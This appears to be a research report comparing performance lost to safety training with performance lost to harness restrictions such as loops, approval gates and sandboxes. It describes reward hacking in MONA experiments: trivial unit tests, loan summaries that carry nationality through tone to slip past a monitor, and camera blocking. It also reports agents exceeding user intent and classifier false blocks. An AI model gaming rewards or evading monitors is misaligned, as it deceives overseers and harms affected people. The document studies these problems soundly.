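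Ordinary reinforcement learning earned a higher training reward than MONA, but its code did worse on the held-out tests. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then a function that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function. Both models had tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

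The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions, because it was already good at such problems and would otherwise have had little left to learn. They note that without this handicap, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would still learn to hack, while one trained with MONA would learn nothing new. This limits what the result shows, since MONA's improvement started from an artificially low level.

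The other feature is how the tests were scored. If the scorer had rewarded only correctness, MONA's objective would have rewarded trivial tests as much as thorough ones. David Lindner, one of MONA's designers, said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) that he thinks the scoring model also somewhat favoured thorough tests, which he considers a fair imitation of a human reviewer. But his team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

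The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone, scoring +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time, because the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

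Ordinary reinforcement learning beat that ceiling while almost never triggering the monitor. The model's summaries conveyed nationality through tone, describing the same finances in more doubtful terms when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, its score fell sharply. MONA scored roughly 0.4, and the same change did not affect its score. Lindner suspects that stronger training might still teach a MONA model to pick up accidental traces of nationality in its own summaries.

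The researchers also tried a more accurate kind of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let it decide the loan, and used the result as the approval score. The hack returned because the summariser learned to sway the frozen model through tone. This limits how a developer can recover lost performance, since approval based on real outcomes is more informative but also rewards whatever trick produced the outcome. If the overseer played every task through to the end and scored the result, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

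### The camera experiment

The third experiment allowed longer sequences, of up to 50 moves. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes towards a hole in one corner, which a camera monitors. The designer wants one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first box as well.

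Farquhar and colleagues varied the optimisation horizon, the number of future moves whose rewards count in training. They also varied the quality of the approval. They calculated ideal approval from how promising each position was for an agent that behaved as intended, then added random noise to imitate a poor overseer.

With a horizon of one move and ideal approval, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. A longer horizon made it more likely to block the camera. Noisier approval made the one-move agent fail more often, but even with a lot of noise, the researchers could find an intermediate horizon at which the agent usually did the job without cheating. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. In a version where it took two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons stayed safe. A developer working on a real task would not know how many steps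 a hack requires, so would have to assume a small number.

A longer horizon doesn't always earn more. The researchers built a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91, because the second agent takes a path that looks good at first but ends badly. If training finds the best policy, looking ahead to the end always does at least as well as any shorter horizon.

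### A cost that changes sign

In the camera task, the agent trains on an observed reward that gives a point for each box. The ideal reward gives a point for the first box and takes one away for each further box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final behaviour from data that the DeepMind team released. After training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

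We can calculate an average score under each rule from these rates if we assume that every hack put two boxes in the hole and ignore the charge for moves.

| | Ordinary training | MONA | Cost of MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Ideal reward | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.92 |

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, myopic training lowers the observed reward by nearly half. Myopic training scores higher on the ideal reward, because the ordinary agent used its extra ability to block the camera.

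Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total observed reward and MONA doesn't, so MONA will nearly always score lower when a developer measures both with the training reward. MONA's advantage on the intended task depends on that reward being wrong, and the researchers designed all three tasks so that it was. The experiments show that myopic training can have a negative alignment tax when an agent can exploit a flawed reward, but not how often the rewards developers use on real products are that flawed.

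A fourth task, which the researchers left out of their main results, shows that a flawed reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by agreeing to take turns winning at very low prices. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tried several ways of colluding, such as hinting at their spending limits, but went back to competing, so MONA had no hack to prevent. MONA agents also competed.

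### Strategies an overseer can't foresee

When the reward is correct, myopic training can lose performance only where the overseer fails to foresee an action's consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward a perfect agent would go on to earn, MONA finds the best possible policy, because the approval term restores the future reward that the myopic objective removed. They also prove that if approval equals the future reward some expert would earn, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. At each step, it picks the best action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards. Both proofs assume perfect training.

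Farquhar and colleagues use Move 37 as an example of what gets lost. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder at first, but experts later judged it brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such a move because training rewarded it for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would probably have given this one a low score. The researchers conclude that this move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

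Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubts the example. Lee thought hard about the move, and commentators found it unusual but began to understand it fairly quickly. Filan suspects that a top player in 2016 might have rated it well, though a strong amateur would not have. He thinks the openings that Go programs have since introduced are better examples, because people often understand one only after playing it forward about ten moves. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, might recover many of them.

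Lindner accepts that MONA would miss some exceptional moves but expects it to go well beyond human level, because judging an idea is easier than having it. He often recognises excellent research proposals that he would not have come up with, so an agent trained on his approval could become a better researcher than he is. This is an argument by analogy, and Go would be a good test of it. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed that amateur. The true reward in Go is known, so any shortfall against ordinary training would be a real loss of ability. Neither Filan nor Lindner knew of anyone who had tried this.

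Other research on long tasks suggests that the Go example may exaggerate the loss. The final result of a board game is a clear signal, but *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, reports that a single reward at the end of a task becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. Researchers who only want more capable agents are therefore also looking for ways to reward individual steps. They usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards, which preserves the incentive for multi-step hacks. But if step-by-step feedback is valuable anyway, a developer who switches to MONA gives up less than the loss of Move 37 implies.

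When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA in January 2025, they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time. They thought developers could probably detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm, and advised trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them, because ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

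Reward hacking has since become easy to produce in small open models. In *Steering RL Training*, a Qwen model learned to hack its reward in every observed run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and did so 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. *Steering RL Training* tested monitors and inoculation prompting as remedies. Inoculation prompting asks for the hack during training and removes the request afterwards. These results weaken any assumption that hacking is rare, but they don't overturn the advice, which depends on whether developers can notice the hacking, as they could in that experiment.

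### Replacing the ideal overseer

The camera experiment used approval calculated from a perfect solution to the task, which no developer of a useful product would have. Heath, an independent researcher, instead used approval learned from examples. He trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves, one to predict whether the agent would end up behaving as intended and the other to predict whether it would end up hacking. The reward was the difference between their predictions.

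In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. At face value, the imperfect overseer lowered the rate of intended behavior by 88 percentage points.

Most of that gap may have nothing to do with the overseer. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the DeepMind runs lasted about a million. He says the cause is probably too little training, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers may also have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Separating these causes would require training agents with ideal and learned approval for the same number of steps, and repeating the runs, since most of Heath's results come from a single run. His figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from the released data, so they don't independently confirm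 the PPO result, although he did rerun the simpler version of the experiment.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of MONA on a model larger than Gemini 1.5 Flash. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that his team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because the language models they started with were too weak as agents for reinforcement learning to improve them. He also conceded that nobody would build a coding assistant the way his experiment did. Until someone trains a capable agent with and without MONA on work that people want done, it will remain unknown whether MONA would raise or lower a commercial product's performance, and by how much.

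### A short training horizon in a long loop

MONA changes the model's weights without changing the harness, so any ability lost is an alignment tax. A MONA-trained model can still act over many steps, although "myopic" may suggest an assistant that stops after one. The camera agent was trained with a horizon of one move, but it still made as many moves as it needed to get the box into the hole. A developer could put a MONA-trained model into the Codex loop and let it work for hours.

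A step in MONA can also be long. Lindner suggests letting an agent work for an hour and then judging whether its approach is good, whereas ordinary training might let it work for a day and judge the result. He would choose the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. A one-hour step of coding might contain hundreds of tool calls. At the other extreme, Lindner considers today's RLHF almost MONA already, because it typically optimises a single response. Developers nonetheless run chatbots trained that way in agentic loops.

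A developer can just as easily do the reverse, training a model on the final results of day-long coding tasks and then deploying it in a chat window that allows one answer and no tools. Any performance the product loses compared with the same model running in a loop is an architectural cost.

Shortening the loop after long-horizon training doesn't undo what the model has learned, either. In the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash make decisions from summaries written by the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Early in training, the slanted summaries influenced the frozen model almost as much as the model that had written them. A lender who used the trained model only to write summaries and another system to make the decisions could still have ended up rejecting English applicants.

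Training can also produce behaviour that looks like a restriction in the harness. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that learn to use a computer's command line by imitating recordings of a more capable model. Agents trained on only the early part of each recording tended to give up too soon, and those trained on very long stretches kept working when they should have stopped. Because these agents learned without rewards, the result doesn't test myopic objectives. A user who watched an agent quit halfway through a job could easily blame a step limit in the harness when the cause was the agent's training.

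## Performance given up by removing the loop, gating actions or narrowing scope

A step limit in the harness can make an agent stop partway through a task. The model might have finished if the software had let it continue, so this loss is an architectural cost. Without an agentic loop, a system can't react to results or fix its own errors. Gating actions makes the system wait, blocks some harmless actions and leads the model to look for workarounds. Narrowing the scope rules out some tasks entirely. Researchers and companies have measured each of these losses to some extent, but nearly always on systems they built themselves.

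### Acting without seeing the results

An assistant without a loop must fix a failing test in one attempt, using only the files the harness put in its prompt. It can't open another file if the code depends on it, and it can't run the test to check the fix. The programmer has to do both and then ask again.

Errors add up quickly without feedback. Suppose a job takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Without feedback, it completes the job only if all ten steps are right, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the model instead sees the result of each step, notices any mistake and can retry that step once, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the whole job with probability 0.9975¹⁰, or about 98%. Real agents gain less than this, because a model that misread a request will often misread it again, and some mistakes, such as sending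 an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

In some systems, which fall between a single answer and a free loop, the model plans its tool calls in advance and the harness then carries out the plan. Security researchers like this design because a hostile web page can't add steps to a plan that is already written. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) measures the performance lost with a version of this design called GAAP, built for personal assistants that handle private data such as passport numbers. The model writes its plan as a short program. Before it runs a call, GAAP traces where each item of private data would go. The plan can also mark points at which selected results go back to the model, which then writes the next part. GAAP thus keeps a loop, but the model sees less, and less often, than in an ordinary agent.

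The researchers compared GAAP with an ordinary looping agent on the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They assumed the user approved every request to share data, so refused permissions could not lower GAAP's score. On AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks that the user's first message mostly spells out, the two systems did about equally well. On AgentDyn, which has 60 tasks in which unexpected things happen, GAAP did 10% worse. This is consistent with a loop mattering most when the first message leaves a lot to find out.

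In one failed task, the agent had to buy something, and its plan ruled out a second checkout attempt, a sensible precaution against paying twice. The shop then required a one-time passcode and a second attempt, which the agent never made. In another task, the plan, written before any model had seen the inbox, had a helper model find the latest email about resetting a password. The helper picked a message from an unsafe address, and the rest of the plan used that address without checking it. Stanley and colleagues attribute failures like these, in about 4% of all tasks, to GAAP's structure. In another 2% or so, the model misunderstood the task, and they are unsure whether GAAP contributed.

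They also tested CaMeL, an earlier system that bars iteration entirely, and it did worse than GAAP on AgentDojo. But they ran CaMeL on GPT-5, because it performed much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, so its score reflects both the harness and the different model. CaMeL completed none of the tasks on AgentDyn, according to the benchmark's designers. Stanley and colleagues believe this is because CaMeL can't handle tasks that go beyond the first message. That is plausible, but CaMeL also enforces a fixed policy on where data may go, which may have contributed to the failures.

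Planning ahead was also slow and expensive. GAAP took 188 seconds per task on average, compared with 28 for the ordinary agent, and running both benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25. Much of the extra money went on output tokens, because a model that plans without seeing the results of its actions has to write instructions for several possible situations, only one of which occurs. On AgentDojo, GAAP completed about as many tasks as the ordinary agent at more than three times the price.

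### Handing the next step to the model

Developers sometimes remove such a restriction after using it for a while. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentX-Model, a system that designs and tests improvements to an online business's recommendation models. One agent reads papers and past results and proposes experiments, and another runs them.

At first, the proposal-writing part followed a sequence of reading, checking and repair steps that engineers had written in code. A language model did the work within each step, but the code determined which step came next. Papers with new methods and new business settings often didn't fit, so the engineers had to code another branch to determine what to read or repair. Eventually, they let the model choose what evidence to inspect and how to revise its proposal. The harness still controls permissions,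 budgets, output checks and delivery, and a separate reviewing agent must still approve each proposal.

The free loop brought new problems. The agent could keep reading without ever settling on a proposal, fill its context with unneeded material, or restart a broad investigation after a small comment from the reviewer. The engineers then made it submit a complete proposal first and fix only what blocked approval. They also set limits on time, the number of revisions and attempts that make no progress. In the experiments, many runs finished with a worse version than one the agent had already produced, so the system keeps the code and measurements from every round.

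Yang and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two designs. Over about 25 days, the new system completed 636 model-changing experiments, and 560 of them beat the existing business model on a standard ranking measure, but there is no matching figure for the coded workflow. The engineers also hadn't chosen the workflow as a safety measure. Still, the workflow they describe takes up engineers' time, a loss that benchmarks would miss. Even if a coded workflow handles every case its designers foresaw, each new kind of case needs more programming.

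### Waiting for approval

Gating actions leaves the loop in place but interrupts it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions during a run. According to the paper, a single request to Claude Code, such as restructuring the login code, can set off dozens of prompts.

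*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security layer that checks an agent's tool calls. Before the agent starts, the model drafts rules for the task, listing the websites, folders and commands it should need, and the user can correct them. ClawGuard then runs calls that match the allowed list and blocks calls that match the forbidden list. It asks the user to approve any other call, and blocks the call if the user refuses or doesn't answer in time. Zhao, Li and colleagues measured how ordinary work is affected when nobody answers these requests.

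The researchers gave harmless tasks to five models in OpenClaw, an agent framework, under three conditions: without ClawGuard, with ClawGuard refusing every action that needed approval, and with ClawGuard allowing up to three approvals per task. In the third condition, a task that needed more approvals counted as a failure. The figures below show how much of the unrestricted agent's performance remained, averaged over the five models.

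| Benchmark | All approvals refused | Up to three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (300 software repairs) | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| AgentBench-OS (166 operating-system tasks) | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| WebArena (812 browser tasks) | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| Average | 87.4% | 95.1% |

These figures are shares of each model's normal score, so a model that normally completes 50% of the WebArena tasks would complete about 39% after the average loss with no approvals. Performance fell most on browser tasks because the agent visits many different pages, which makes it hard to list in advance what it will need. Software repairs mostly involve a few operations on local files.

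Allowing up to three approvals recovered about three fifths of the lost performance, but someone had to be available and spend time giving them. Zhao and colleagues measured the extra tokens, which averaged 5.0%, but not the burden of approvals over long sessions. They also acknowledge that they tested only one agent framework.

The performance loss also varied between models. When approvals were refused, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its performance and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. ClawGuard relies on the agent's own model to draft the rules, and the researchers think that stronger models draft more precise ones. If so, the loss depends on the particular pairing of model and harness, and a developer can't assume that another model will lose the same amount.

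Storing the user's answers also reduces waiting. GAAP asks the user whether a particular item of data may go to a particular recipient, stores the decision, and doesn't ask about that pair again. Over 100 tasks it made 1.5 requests per task, compared with 3.8 with stored permissions switched off. One early task needed 57 requests without them and 7 with them. The saving may be smaller in practice, because a language model wrote 80 of the 100 tasks as variations on the other 20, and similar tasks reuse the same permissions. Conseca, which uses a model to write a policy for each task, made 0.2 requests per task but allowed some disclosures of private data that GAAP stopped.

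Permission requests also have to be specific enough for users to answer sensibly. GAAP uses a description of each tool to ask whether one file may go to one address. Without these descriptions, it would have to ask whether to share the whole file system with everyone reachable by email. Developers have to write the descriptions, which takes minutes for each server that provides tools.

### Harmless actions that a gate blocks

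An automatic gate removes most of the waiting but sometimes blocks safe work. Claude Code's auto mode tries to limit this by checking only some actions. Reading files and editing them within the project go ahead unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to a classifier, which first runs a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check flags an action, a slower one reasons about the action before deciding.

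Anthropic tested its two-stage classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The fast check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. At those rates, a session that sends 200 harmless actions to the classifier would have about 17 wrongly blocked by the fast check alone, and fewer than one on average with both checks. Adding the slower check also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share that got past the classifier rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted less protection in return for fewer interruptions, but 52 cases are too few to measure the loss precisely.

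A wrongly blocked action usually requires one extra attempt. If blocks accumulate in a run with no user to ask, such as an automated overnight job, the harness ends the process, and the task fails instead of just taking longer.

A command's text often doesn't show whether it is safe. For example, `make clean` runs whatever the project's build file lists under "clean", which may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files it changed and what it tried to contact. A model then uses that record to decide whether to keep the changes. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

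To measure how often harmless commands were blocked, the researchers made 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and command, except that the command ran different code. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins. Gates that read only text couldn't tell the twins apart, so when they blocked a dangerous command, they blocked its twin too. The researchers designed the test around this weakness, so it doesn't show how often such gates block harmless work in ordinary use. Caper normally runs commands with the network off, because it can't undo anything that has left the isolated copy. Tasks that need to download something therefore fail unless an administrator has approved the source.

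### How people respond to the prompts

A person who reads each prompt carefully may give good protection in return for the delay. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is weak evidence that few users do so, because most of the commands they see are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to code in a test environment and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for.

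The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer at work, so they may have been less careful. The commands were also easier to recognise as dangerous than the 52 real cases, where auto mode missed more. Even so, the gap is large, and it suggests that a gate can cause its full delay and still stop very little.

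Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan comes up once, when the user has an opinion about how to do the work, whereas a permission prompt interrupts them to approve one command among dozens. Approval gates may therefore reduce performance less and catch more problems if they come at a few points where the user has a real decision to make.

People also switch gates off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Wang and colleagues point out that such exceptions build up and that current products do nothing to narrow them. An experiment that keeps the gate always on will overstate both the delay and the protection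 that these users get.

Anthropic's figure of about 25% more pull requests for auto mode users compares one kind of gate with another, because auto mode still checks actions. It therefore doesn't measure how much more people would produce with no gate. It also counts pull requests without considering their size or quality.

### Tasks outside the scope

Limiting a system's scope mainly rules tasks out rather than slowing them down. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that combines a gate with a scope limit. A policy program checks each action an agent proposes, and a separate program executes approved actions inside an operating-system sandbox that restricts where they can write.

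Jing, an independent researcher, ran 54 legitimate operations through the system. The policy gate refused none. With a simulated sandbox added, the system refused 11, or 20.4%. A review of each case found that the simulation had misclassified five read-only file operations as writes. Excluding those five leaves six refusals, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%.

Jing traces the remaining loss to a mismatch between two settings. The gate lets the agent write to the workspace and to an area for temporary files, but the sandbox lets it write only to the folder where the session is running. The gate could therefore approve an operation that the sandbox then blocks. Matching the two settings would probably recover some of the lost tasks, so not all of the 11.1% is an unavoidable result of the safety measures. However, the sandbox cut the share of harmful test commands that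 got through from 30.8% to 7.7%.

The zero for the policy gate may understate the performance lost. The gate can allow an action, refuse it or ask a person, and Jing's headline figures count a request for approval as if the agent had granted it, so a legitimate operation that had to wait for a person counts as completed. Jing's system refuses a request that goes unanswered for a fixed time, so an agent running overnight might lose more than the 11.1%.

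These tests understate the loss because none of them includes work that lies wholly outside the limits. A benchmark of jobs that fit inside Codex's sandbox would have the same problem. AgentX-Model's agents may change how a recommendation model uses its inputs, but they can't collect new inputs or redefine what the model predicts, so they couldn't add a new signal about what customers want even if that were the best available improvement. GAAP relies on tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. Stanley and colleagues left out coding agents because these often write and run their own shell scripts, where it is much harder to trace where data goes.

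Product designers have to choose how much to restrict a system by default, and Wang and colleagues criticise both extremes. Aider, a coding assistant with no sandbox, doesn't obstruct the user but offers no protection if something goes wrong. Codex's container without network access is safe but obstructive. No product in their survey could both widen and narrow its scope in a principled way as a task developed. ClawGuard uses drafted rules to try to fit the scope to each task, and its results suggest that this works well when the model can predict what a task will need and less well on the open web.

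### When the restricted system does better

A restriction can also improve performance. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built a layer between a language model and a business application that keeps records of clients, tasks and invoices. The layer shows the model only the actions the current user has permission to take. It checks the details of each action before running it, asks the user to choose when a name matches several records, and holds multi-step workflows until the user confirms them.

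Researchers ran 25 scenarios with a layer of restrictions fully on, and the same 25 with its permission filter, checks and confirmation step switched off. Both versions used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the same set of actions. The restricted version completed more scenarios, 23 compared with 17, and made no harmful changes, while the unrestricted version changed the wrong client's records twice. The restricted version was slower, at about 6.0 seconds per action compared with 4.5.

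Sohail and Haider credit much of this to structured error messages. When a user asked for a new client called Acme, the restricted version rejected the action and listed the missing fields, email and phone. The model asked the user for them and finished in one more round. In the unrestricted version, the incomplete request reached the application, which returned only a message that it had failed to create the client. The model guessed at the missing details and succeeded on its third attempt.

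This mechanism saved time, but it explains little of the gap in completed tasks. Both versions completed every scenario with incomplete information. The unrestricted version failed eight scenarios, and the restricted version completed six of them. Five of those six involved either an ambiguous name or a workflow with several steps. The sixth was a routine task, and the researchers do attribute that failure to an uninformative error message.

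When a user asked to update John's phone number and three clients were called John, the restricted version listed them and asked which one. The unrestricted model picked one and reported success, but the user then found that it had applied the wrong data. In workflows with several steps, such as creating a client and then an invoice for that client, the unrestricted model sent all the actions in quick succession and failed every time. The restricted version had to pause for confirmation, and because an invoice needs an existing client, the pause may have mattered more than the user's approval. A harness that waited for each action's result before running the next might have done just as well without asking for approval.

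A person also stepped in during 8 of the restricted version's 25 scenarios, to confirm a plan or pick a client, and in none of the unrestricted version's. Part of the gain therefore came from information that only the user had. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting an agent ask about unclear requests improved task success by up to 74%. But the count of completed tasks leaves out the user's effort in answering questions in about a third of them.

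With only 25 scenarios, chance could also have produced the gap. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as separate samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. Both versions faced the same scenarios, though, so it is arguably fairer to look only at the six on which they differed. All six favoured the restricted version. If neither version were better, all six would favour the same one about 3% of the time. Neither number is very reliable, because Sohail and Haider ran each scenario once per version, on their own system, with a model whose answers vary from run to run. They also chose more awkward cases than a normal working day would contain, to provoke failures. The restricted version completed all six routine tasks, and the unrestricted one completed five.

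The choice of unrestricted system for comparison matters more than the statistics. An error message that names the missing fields doesn't restrict the model, and a developer could provide one without a gate. When Sohail and Haider switched off the checks, they also removed the useful messages that came with them, so the unrestricted version had less information as well as more freedom. A version with the same messages, a pause between dependent actions and no limits on what the model could do would be a stronger baseline, but they did not test one.

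## Separating the two costs by experiment, and the hard cases

Sohail and Haider changed the software around a single model, while most of the safety-training experiments changed a model's weights and then tested it on exam questions. To find how much of the performance loss comes from each kind of safeguard in a product that combines them, a developer has to run four systems on the same tasks: the model with and without safety training, each in a full harness and in a bounded one.

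### Four scores

The untuned model in this experiment is the helpful-only version. The full harness has no safety limits, and the bounded harness has at least one. Suppose each system attempts the same 100 coding tasks and completes the following numbers of them, which are invented for this example.

| | Full harness | Bounded harness |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 70 | 50 |
| Tuned model | 62 | 49 |

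Let *m*₀ be the untuned model, *m*₁ the tuned one, *h*₀ the full harness and *h*₁ the bounded one. Each loss is a difference between two of the scores.

| Loss | Definition | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tax in the full harness | *P*(*m*₀, *h*₀) − *P*(*m*₁, *h*₀) | 70 − 62 = 8 |
| Alignment tax in the bounded harness | *P*(*m*₀, *h*₁) − *P*(*m*₁, *h*₁) | 50 − 49 = 1 |
| Architectural cost for the untuned model | *P*(*m*₀, *h*₀) − *P*(*m*₀, *h*₁) | 70 − 50 = 20 |
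| Architectural cost for the tuned model | *P*(*m*₁, *h*₀) − *P*(*m*₁, *h*₁) | 62 − 49 = 13 |
| Total | *P*(*m*₀, *h*₀) − *P*(*m*₁, *h*₁) | 70 − 49 = 21 |

Subtracting the effect of training first gives an alignment tax of 8 and an architectural cost of 13. Subtracting the effect of the harness first gives an alignment tax of 1 and an architectural cost of 20. Both are valid ways to divide the total of 21.

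The order matters because some tasks can fail for two reasons. These scores would result if 1 task failed only because of the training, 13 failed only because of the harness, and another 7 would fail with either one. One of those 7 might require the agent to download a password-testing tool, which the tuned model refuses to do and the bounded harness blocks because it has no network access. All 7 failures appear to come from whichever safeguard the developer counts first.

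The interaction is the difference between the loss from both safeguards together and the sum of the losses from each alone. Training alone reduces the number of completed tasks by 8 and the harness alone reduces it by 20, for a sum of 28. The total loss with both is 21, so the interaction is 7 and the losses overlap. The total loss can also exceed the sum. If the tuned model completed only 35 tasks in the bounded harness, the total loss would be 35, which is 7 more than the sum of the separate losses.

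The right figure depends on the decision. A company that will keep its product in a sandbox and is deciding whether to add refusal training should expect to lose 1 task. A company that already has a tuned model and is deciding whether to add the sandbox should expect to lose 13. Someone who wants to divide up the total can average each safeguard's loss over the two orders of adding them, which gives 4.5 tasks for training and 16.5 for the sandbox. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives each safeguard half of the 7 shared tasks. It is a fair way to divide the loss, but a developer who dropped the training would recover 1 task with the sandbox in place or 8 without it, not 4.5.

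Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 100 tasks, chance gives each score a standard error of nearly 5 points. The interaction combines all four scores, so its standard error would be about 10 points if the scores were independent. A true interaction of 7 points could then easily look like none. Reducing the standard error to half the interaction would take nearly 800 tasks. Using the same tasks for every system reduces this error, because a task that is hard for one system is usually hard for the others.

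The size of the interaction also depends on whether the alignment tax is measured in points or as a share of the untuned score. If the tuned model completed 44 tasks in the bounded harness, the tax would be 6 points there and 8 in the other harness, an interaction of 2 points. As a share of the untuned score, the tax would be about 12% in the bounded harness and 11% in the other, so there would be almost no interaction. Researchers who report an interaction should therefore say whether they subtracted scores or divided them.

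### Keeping everything else fixed

The choice of harness can change a model's score a lot. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and file reading. One harness was a plain agentic loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a plan before acting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% in the harness with three roles. The experiment doesn't measure either of the two costs, because the harnesses weren't safety restrictions and the models weren't compared with untuned versions.

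That gap reflects the tools as well as the loop, because the plain loop came with a different set of tools, including a full web browser in place of a search tool. Errors in Anthropic's API also broke many of the Opus runs, mostly in the two more structured harnesses. If the broken runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 14. Similarly, if a bounded harness crashed more often than the full one, the crashes would make its performance cost look larger.

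The company that serves the model can also affect the result. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, treats the provider as a factor to hold fixed, because two providers may advertise the same model but give it different system instructions or handle its context differently.

Each model also has to appear in more than one harness. Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests command-line work. On its public leaderboard, cited in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5 scores 51.8% in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 37.3% in Codex. Both the model and the harness differ, so those two scores can't show how much of the gap comes from each. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly notes that if a harness appears on only one benchmark, a statistical analysis can't separate its general effect from its fit with that benchmark.

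Testing on several benchmarks also guards against misleading averages. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which measured safety rather than ability, found that the choice of harness accounted for only 0.5% of the overall variation but changed one model's score on one benchmark by 47.5 points.

### Measuring the loss in compute

A loss of 8 points on a benchmark is hard to convert into money. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed measuring lost performance in computing power instead. An aligned model may need more computing power when generating answers to perform as well as the unaligned model it came from. His performance tax, one of the three, is that increase as a percentage.

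One way to use the extra compute is best-of-*n*, in which the model generates *n* answers and a checker picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice as much compute, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's other example, a model needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, and he calculates a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%.

By Leike's own definition, the tax is 30%. If one answer takes one unit of compute, the unaligned model uses 100 units on 100 tasks. The aligned model uses 90 units on the easy tasks and 40 on the other ten, or 130 in total. It would use 140 only if it answered all 100 tasks once, discarded the ten bad answers and generated four new ones for each. A developer might do that, but keeping the first answer as one of the four would take less compute. Leike's best-of-2 example also assumes that the model keeps its first answer, since otherwise the tax would be 200%. In general, best-of-*n*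 on a fraction *f* of tasks increases compute by a fraction *f*(*n* − 1).

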